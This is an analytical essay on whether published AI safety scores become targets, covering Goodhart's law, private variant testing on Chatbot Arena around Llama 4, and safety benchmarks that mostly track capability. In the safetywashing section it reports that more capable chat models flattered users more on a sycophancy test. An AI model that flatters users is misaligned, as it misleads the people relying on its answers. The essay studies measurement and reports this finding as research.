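# Does Publishing AI Safety Scores Turn Them into Targets? Leaderboards, Model Cards and the Evidence

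## What leaderboards and model cards report, and what makes a score a target

AI safety scores are numbers meant to show how safe, honest or well aligned an AI model is. "Aligned" roughly means that the model behaves as its developers and users intend. Developers compute some scores on their own models, and outside testers compute others. Most scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people can use to test several models the same way. HarmBench, for instance, is a collection of harmful requests, and its score is the share that an attacker can get a model to fulfil.

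The public sees these scores in leaderboards, model cards and system cards. A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more tests. It might rank them by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals to answer, among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. A system card also covers the surrounding product and its safeguards. A typical safety score in a system card is the share of test scenarios in which the model deceived its user.

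Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted to prevent failures like those of commercial face recognition systems, which made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered these errors only after the systems were in use, because the systems came with little documentation of their performance. The proposed card was a one- to two-page record with nine parts: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It was to report results separately for each group. One of the two sample cards covered a system that detects toxic comments, with its accuracy split by the group a comment mentions.

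Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to help people both fix models and compare them. Their list of beneficiaries includes practitioners who track a model's performance over time, policymakers, organisations deciding what to adopt, and developers who look at rival models before training their own. They expected comparison to provide the incentive, since a card would help potential users pick the right model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, offers some evidence of a reward, finding that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. That finding concerns having a card at all and leaves open whether a better number on the card brings any reward.

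Safety scores are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no single protocol that covers many aspects of safety and that testers apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations differ in the threats they test, the number of tries they give an attacker, and who or what judges the answers.

### One score from dashboard to launch

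Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 questions about medicines and counts the answers in which its model makes up a dose. In January, the rate on the internal dashboard is 8%. Engineers read the 80 bad answers, find that half involve children, repair the training data, and get the rate down to 5%. This is diagnostic use, in which people use the score to find and fix faults and no reward or penalty depends on its level. If someone then swaps in harder questions and the rate rises to 7%, the team has learned something and isn't penalized for the higher rate.

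In March a manager rules that no model may ship with a score above 3%. This moves the score into accountability use, in which people judge, compare, reward or penalise the party behind the model. The team has four candidate versions, at 2.9%, 3.3%, 3.4% and 3.6%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a rate near 3% by about half a percentage point either way, so the four may well be equally good. The team ships the one at 2.9%. In May the launch announcement prints that figure beside a rival's 4.1%, and customers, journalists and the rival's managers can then use it too.

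A target is a score that a developer tries to improve for the score's own sake, through what it trains, which version it releases or what it reports. If the company chose which version to release based on the medicine score rather than the doses, the score became a target in March, two months before anyone outside the company saw it. Publication then brought in more judges and perhaps more pressure.

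### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

Most discussion of targets relies on "Goodhart's law", the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once it is used to influence people's behavior. That summary combines three different claims.

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was then at the Bank of England, writing about monetary policy. Estimated links between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates were failing in most developed countries, and the link usually failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not accidental ones. Sales of wedding rings, for example, predict births a year or so later.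 But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings, and the link would fail without anyone cheating. Goodhart's sentence implies only that the old relationship stops being reliable, not that the goal itself suffers.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a broader claim in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979): "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." In one of his examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items. Campbell described the evidence as mostly anecdotal and proposed that the pattern held at least in the United States. He still thought achievement tests could be valuable where teachers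 aim at general competence.

The most quoted version is the shortest: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin's reading of Goodhart. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) uses the example of the upper second-class degree, which separates students less well as it becomes the result everyone expects. Her wording omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", and gives no mechanism. It also doesn't imply that the thing measured gets worse, since students who all reach an upper second may have learned plenty.

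Goodhart's sentence applies when people use a number for control, Campbell's when they use it to make decisions, and Strathern's when it becomes a target. None of the three mentions publication, and none applies to a number on a web page that nobody acts on.

### How a score comes apart from the property

What customers want from the medicine score is a model that handles dose questions well. The 2.9% can drift away from that in several ways:

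- Selecting on noise: the team ships the luckiest of four equally good versions and prints its lucky score.
- Training on the test: engineers put the 1,000 questions into the training data, and the model learns those answers and few others.
- Choosing what to report: the announcement leaves out the questions about children, where the model still does badly.
- Pushing a real but imperfect correlation to its extreme: models that make up fewer doses are usually better at medicine, until somebody trains one that declines every dose question and scores a perfect 0%.

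In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a standard classification, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the cases slightly differently. They call selection on noise "regressional" and the push to extremes "extremal". In "causal" cases, somebody's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, for example by changing the measure directly. "Adversarial" cases involve a second party with aims of its own. Training on the test and selective reporting can be either causal or adversarial, depending on whose goal is considered.

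Selection on noise is the mildest of these and, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, unavoidable with an inexact measure, but its effect can still be sizeable. If a developer tests twenty equally good private variants (unreleased versions of a model tested under anonymous names) and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level. The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, is partly about this effect.

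How much harm the other kinds of pressure do depends on the shape of the error. The usual model is M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the property and ξ is everything in the score that is not the property. Optimising then means looking only at models whose score exceeds some bar m, and raising the bar. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, solve the case where G and ξ follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ. For a high bar,

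E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the bar brings about 0.8 of a point of the real thing. Yet the correlation between score and property among the models above the bar shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" case, and it fits leaderboards uncomfortably well. A developer that chases such a score really does end up with a better model, while a customer who uses it to choose among the top five learns less and less. Taken literally, then, Strathern's sentence is half right here: the measure has become poor at ranking the leaders and is still a decent thing to aim at.

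The result changes when ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that if the error has a heavier power-law tail than the property, the two become negatively correlated among top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a worse case, in which large errors occur with low values of the property, much like the model that declines everything. In that case, the average of G above the bar falls towards zero as the bar rises. In one version of their formula, doubling the bar cuts the average to a quarter.

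Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are writing about the training of general-purpose AI, where an algorithm optimises an objective very hard, so their argument applies less easily to a company choosing among a handful of finished versions. The formulas don't establish which case is normal either. They describe a threshold that rises without limit, whereas a percentage stops at 100, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of error tails in real applications as future work.

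### Three questions that people run together

The complaint that some leaderboard has "fallen to Goodhart's law" can mean any of these:

1. Did publication make the score a target?
2. Did targeting break the link between the score and the property?
3. Did readers end up believing something false?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean the answer to the next is yes. The medicine score became a target without being published, and a developer can publish a score that it never trains for. A targeted score can still be linked to real outcomes. If the team reaches 2.9% by repairing the training data, patients see fewer made-up doses, even though the marketing department wanted the number. That link can also break without misleading anyone, for example if the announcement says that the model trained on the test questions.

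Readers can also misinterpret a score that nobody has targeted. The test may lack construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. Some safety scores, for example, have a high capabilities correlation, meaning that they rank models in much the same order as a summary score of general ability. Readers may also mistake a chance difference between scores for a real one. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban).

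### Signs of targeting

Outsiders rarely see how a version is chosen, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring a mechanism from a symptom, and their warning applies to each of the signs below. These signs also don't establish that publication is the cause, since an internal limit like the manager's 3% rule can create the same temptations.

- A documented decision made for the score. This might be a message, a paper or a release note showing that the developer trained, chose or held back a version because of its number. It is the most direct evidence available. The innocent explanation is that the number was the best guide to the property anyone had: an engineer who simply wants fewer made-up doses will also pick the version with the lowest rate.
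- A rise that does not show up on a held-out test of the same property, meaning a test whose questions or answers the developer has not seen. Say the medicine rate improves from 8% to 2.9%, but a pharmacist's fresh questions still give 7%. The fresh questions may just be harder, or cover other drugs. Luck also plays a part, because a version picked for its low rate will usually do a little worse on a second test. With four equally good candidates and 1,000 questions that explains about half a point, not four.
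- Selective reporting, which is publishing favourable results and leaving out others that the developer obtained. Developers do have good reasons to drop tests. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, with the top models too close together for small gaps to mean much. Leaving out one of those hides little. Leaving out the children's questions hides a lot.
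- Scores bunched just inside a limit. Ten releases in a row between 2.7% and 3.0% would look odd if the model's earlier rates had ranged from 1% to 8%. But a team that has met the limit may sensibly turn to other faults, and whoever set the limit may have drawn it where most models already stood. Fresh questions help here as well: if several of the ten then land well above 3%, luck or tuning probably got them under it.

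## Private testing before release on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities launched the leaderboard in 2023. Its operator was called LMArena during the events of 2025 and is now called Arena.

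Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes rather than by safety, and a model can win votes without being honest or safe. But few leaderboards offer such detailed evidence of what developers do with scores before the public sees them. Meta appears to have privately tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, while the medicine team in the earlier example chose from only four.

### From votes to a score

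Simply counting wins would punish a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method also common in sports and gaming. It gives each model i a strength βi and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts each strength to a friendlier scale, on which the score is R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

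P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

A model rated 1300 should win about 64% of its battles against a model rated 1200, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. With a 20-point lead, it should win only about 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the audit that set off most of the dispute described here, explains that the ranks are reliable only if three conditions hold. The votes must be a fair sample of how each model performs. If model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Finally, a chain of battles must connect every pair of models.

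Votes are also noisy. Between evenly matched models, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4, a family of downloadable models, and an entry for one of them, Maverick, appeared near the top of the board. The entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the Maverick that people could download. LMArena acknowledged this on 8 April in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, added the downloadable version to the board and promised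 to update its rules.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026, telling the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for different ...", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving on poor terms and had said that he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the original Llama, so he was speaking as a senior colleague rather than a participant. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta had earlier attributed people's trouble replicating the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun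 Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

Cloud services can't explain the Arena entry, because the version that scored highly was a different model from the one Meta released for download. Meta seems to have entered it for the public ranking, though it may also have been trying out a chat style for its own products. This is probably about as close as outsiders will get to a documented case of a decision made for a score.

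### 27 versions in a month

The audit by Singh and colleagues covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. LMArena removes battles with private variants from the data it releases, so between January and March 2025 the auditors ran a script that entered 5,864 battles on the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. By their count, Google had 10 private variants on the main board, Amazon had 7, and Meta had 27 in a single month, just before the Llama 4 launch. They found 16 more from Meta on the separate board for image tasks, and none from any academic lab.

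Asking a model who it is is an imperfect way to identify it. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and a model that another company had built on Llama might well answer "Llama". Still, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the audit but not the count of 27.

Both sides had an interest in the matter. LMArena was defending its own product, and the audit's lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the board. They started the study after noticing that one of those models was getting few battles. They state this openly, and their co-authors come from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

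Singh and colleagues accuse LMArena of an unstated policy that let a few favoured developers test many versions. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that big labs submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This answers the charge that Cohere was excluded from private testing, although Cohere's variants on the main board were part of the audit, and Cohere had never tested privately there before. It doesn't show that every developer knew the option existed. LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version had not.

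Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves a model from its own computers sees every request voters send, while one that relies on a third party to host its model may ask Arena for only 20% of the battles. The auditors estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena objected to the audit's earlier figure of 8.8% for open models, because its own statistics gave 40.9%. Most of the disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues now count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which people can download under more restrictive licences. The total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's number, but OpenAI and Google still account for a large share of the data.

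Leading developers get more data to learn from partly because Arena shows their models more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the battles that the script sampled, while the peak for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, which is a sensible way to run a website.

The audit found that retiring models while users' requests change would distort the ranking even if no developer had tried to climb it. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the old mix of requests. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena listed only 47 as retired. The share of requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models under a changing mix of tasks and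 retired one halfway, the final order changed.

### How much is the best of 27 worth?

If the versions are all equally good, the winner's extra points come only from picking the highest of several noisy scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, those extra points average about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With 3,000 votes per version, one standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 looks about 13 points better than it is.

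Real versions differ, however, because developers vary the training data and settings. To illustrate how much true scores might vary, Singh and colleagues use a standard deviation of 20 points. Combined with the noise, this gives a total standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21. The best of 27 versions then scores about 42 points above the average version. On a second test with fresh votes, it would keep about 38 points of that lead, because real differences account for 20²/21² of it.

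| Versions tested | Luck alone, 1,000 votes each | Luck alone, 3,000 votes each | Real differences plus luck, 3,000 votes each | What remains on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

The gains are in Arena points. In the two columns for luck alone, nothing would remain on a fresh test.

LMArena ran a simulation based on real Arena data and estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The corresponding figure from Singh and colleagues is 17.7, but they use an approximation, √(2 ln N), that is too high when N is this small. The exact figure for normal noise is 14, about 3 points above LMArena's estimate.

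The dispute was over a much larger number, a simulated gain of about 100 points in an early version of the audit. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation only drew random numbers from a bell curve whose width the auditors had chosen, and that this width determined the whole result. The second version of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and appendix. These figures can't both be right, because more draws can't produce a smaller expected maximum, so the 100 looks like a leftover. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, gives no figure for the gain and no longer names Meta. It refers to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before making one model public in second place. In their conference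 slides, Singh and colleagues kept a simulation in which a developer with a weaker family of models tests several variants and overtakes a developer with a stronger family that submits a single model.

LMArena was right about the width. Even the 50-point figure depends on how much the variants actually differ, and neither Meta nor LMArena has published the 27 variants' scores.

The auditors also ran their own private tests, using Cohere's Aya-Vision models, which handle images as well as text. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, without telling LMArena, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

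LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so their scores do not really differ. That is correct, and it is also the auditors' point, because a developer allowed to keep the higher score gets a small advantage from chance alone. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, two entries of the same model would end up 17 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But it comes from a single pair and, although it spanned nine places on the board, it corresponds to a win rate of just 55%.

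### Which gain is a fault

The gain from luck disappears at once if fresh votes replace the private ones. If Arena adds fresh votes to the private ones instead, the gain shrinks gradually. A gain of 13 points after 3,000 private votes falls to about 6 after 3,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000. LMArena's claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is fair for a popular model that stays on the board for months, but less fair for launch week, when journalists write about the ranking. At the time, LMArena could announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

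The remaining gain comes from picking the version that voters truly prefer, and LMArena doesn't regard this gain as a fault. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes helping to select the best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena also argued, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that it is good if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people.

This is a good defence as long as readers of the board want what the voters want. But an Arena score reflects the voters' taste as well as quality and luck, and taste persists in fresh votes just as quality does. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) gives bulleted lists and answers of a particular length as examples of what tends to win votes. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally useful and had differed only in style. The winner could have kept a 38-point lead through any number of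 fresh votes, and a customer who chose it by rank would have gained only its style. In the notation M = G + ξ, fresh votes shrink the random part of ξ but not the part due to taste.

It is unknown how much of the typical gain reflects taste. One comparison hints that Arena rankings can differ from paying customers' choices. In April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena but first by monthly usage on OpenRouter, a service through which companies switch between models. But usage also depends on price, and Willison notes that a single large customer can move the OpenRouter ranking.

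Selecting models by voter preference is best seen as legitimate product testing, though it makes the public score less informative about anything except voter preference. But in the Maverick case, a score that voters gave to one model appeared beside the name of another, which is unacceptable on any view of what benchmarks are for.

LMArena's first public answer to the audit was that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. If enforced, that rule would have prevented what happened with Maverick, but it doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 versions and releasing the one that scored highest. Willison complained that LMArena hadn't addressed this. He asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. The footnote would be easy to add, and a reader who knew that the leader was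 the best of 27 could subtract up to 13 points for luck. The unreleased variants' scores would also show whether the whole family was strong or one version happened to suit the voters' taste.

### Training on the voters' requests

Developers can also raise an Arena score through training, because some requests repeat even though users write new ones every day. Singh and colleagues looked at nearly 200,000 requests that reached Cohere's models through Arena and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. Because users keep writing new requests, Arena also can't hide its questions from developers who test there.

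To measure how much Arena data helps, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The models then answered 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a fixed test that LMArena had compiled from real user requests, and GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The auditors' abstract reports the increase from the lowest to the highest win rate as a relative gain of 112%.

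LMArena objected that this gain came on a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, and that it supports no claim about Chatbot Arena. The auditors link the two by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But that correlation held across models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for models trained on Arena's own requests. LMArena has the stronger argument here. Nobody put the three copies on the live board, so the size of the gain there is unknown, although some gain seems likely.

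It's also unclear whether the gain is bad. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, did not rise with it (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). But an exam is a poor test of whether a model got better at answering people's requests. It would have been better to test the models on new requests from people who don't use Arena. If the gain had held up there, the Arena data would have been good training data, and the complaint would be about who has access to it.

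### The rules in late 2026

Arena has rewritten its policy since the dispute. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a developer to test several variants under anonymous names, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena keeps each variant in battles until it has at least 1,000 votes, usually more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the results to the developer privately and removes the variant from the site. If the developer later releases that model, Arena treats the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

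The policy also covers the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score on the board at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025, and Arena has followed some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
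|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant, with no retraction | Not adopted. Results stay private, and developers may withdraw variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model for age, price or lack of public access |
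| Sample models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly. Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments, and Arena reweights the votes |
| List every retired model | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list |

Arena adopted measures against luck and swapped models but rejected those that would have exposed or limited selection itself, which fits its view that selection is a service. In April 2025, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The mark now applies to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are "enough". Even with 1,000 votes per variant, luck alone would lift the best of 27 by about 22 points in the private results.

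Arena keeps making small changes to its rules. The 30 April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test of a public model. The current version omits that permission and no longer explicitly mentions extra battles for new and leading models, though it still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

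### Who pays Arena, and who still reads it

Arena now makes its money from the companies it ranks. It became a company in April 2025, the month the audit appeared, and began selling evaluations that September. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with and put its annualised revenue at more than $30 million as of December 2025. The round raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The Next Web (2026) puts Arena's total funding at $250 million. Sacra, an investment research firm, observes that Arena's growth depends on how actively labs test and release models.

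That is a conflict of interest, because a strict cap on private testing would limit something close to what the company sells. Labs were testing variants privately before Arena had a paid product, so the conflict can't explain how the practice began. No evidence has come out that paying improves a model's rank. Publication may not drive all of this testing, since labs buy evaluations to improve their products and would probably test on real users even without a public leaderboard.

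The public leaderboard also gives companies a rank to advertise. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader in every category on LMArena. Sam Hind of the University of Manchester discusses the episode in a study of arena-style evaluation, which ZDNet Korea summarised. Hind uses the term "arena gaming" for tuning a model purely to raise its rank, and worries that developers will settle for beating the leader by a few points when they could be building something more useful. The Google announcement is good evidence that companies use the score to promote themselves, but it can't show whether this has made their models less useful.

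For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. The participants deeply distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as rough guides, and they preferred boards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. The sample is tiny, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interview.

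The same interviews suggest that rank matters less to individual users than the attention it gets implies. Seven of the eight interviewees chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and one put the share at 90%. Pressure to compare against the top-ranked model came up among researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies these models, but not among those in human-computer interaction, systems and privacy.

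## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

A developer can raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model, because some safety tests reward the same knowledge and reasoning as tests of general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many safety benchmarks work like this. Most of the team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

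The models tested are now obsolete, so the figures are a starting point from 2024 and don't describe current systems. But the method works on any set of models.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The models ranged from a version of Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon, with 180 billion. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

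Next they looked for a set of weights, one per test, that would spread the models as far apart as possible once the weighted results were added up. Statisticians call this direction the first principal component. Model i then gets the score

capability_i = B_i1 × w_1 + B_i2 × w_2 + … + B_i12 × w_12

Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the sum works as an overall grade. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56.

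The safety test comes in only at the end. Ren and colleagues turned its score round where necessary, so that higher always means safer, and ranked the models by it. They then compared that order with the order by capability, using the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the first two models have swapped places and so have the last two, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues call ρ the capabilities correlation and would report this value as 80%.

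Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The table shows some of the contrasts.

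| Test | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Picking the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers in short conversations that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the passage gives the answer | 76.8% |
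| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing when the passage leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated with general capability about as closely as SAT scores correlate with ACT scores. They also had an 81.6% correlation with the computing power used in training, so a developer could have moved up the ETHICS ranking by training a model with more computing power.

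Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models score higher on ETHICS because it tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation with capability. They describe the correlations for the latter two tests as low, but one of them is −66.8%, which is not weak. Scores on both tests tended to fall as capability rose, and the more capable models flattered users more.

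The exact figures are uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 92%, and the interval for ambiguous BBQ includes zero. Eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the sample holds less independent information than 26 unrelated models would. On the other hand, the team criticized ETHICS even though some members had helped create that benchmark, as well as MACHIAVELLI and HarmBench.

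### The two halves of BBQ

BBQ tests for social bias with two kinds of question. For example, a model might read a passage about an older and a younger job applicant, then answer which one was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names the older applicant is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version includes the answer, so the model mostly needs to read carefully. More capable models do this better, which explains the 76.8% figure.

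Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless used the disambiguated half as a safety metric, citing the company's report on Gemma, its family of downloadable models. BBQ's creators had presented that half as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. A reader would have been wrong to take a high score on it as proof of low bias.

The complaint goes a little far in treating this half as irrelevant to safety. A model that blames the older applicant after reading that the younger one was at fault is following a stereotype over the text, which is a bias worth knowing about. But most of the differences between models on these questions probably come from reading ability. The case is also about labelling, and it isn't evidence that Google trained Gemma to do well on the questions.

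Scores on the ambiguous half had a correlation with capability of +30.8% among 27 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Among chat models, the correlation was −37.3%. Neither figure is large, but the change of sign is a good reason not to treat a capabilities correlation as a fixed property of a test.

### Same answers, different formula

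Sometimes a safety score partly measures capability because of the formula used to calculate it. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and it matters for safety because people act on confident answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) across all questions. Lower scores are better.

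Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Its score is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time:

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Both are perfectly calibrated. The second looks almost three times worse only because it knows less.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. For a model that gives the same confidence for every answer, the score is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that gives 99% confidence and is right 85% of the time is badly overconfident, yet it scores 0.14² + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.15. Lower scores are better, so it beats a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time, which scores 0.24.

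Across the chat models, good Brier scores correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on the MMLU exam. Ren and colleagues prefer root-mean-square calibration error, which drops the p(1 − p) term, and its correlation was only 20.1%. That rose to 47.9% on another set of questions, so even this measure partly reflects ability. The Brier score is suitable for comparing two calibration methods on one model whose accuracy stays the same, but it is misleading when used to rank different models.

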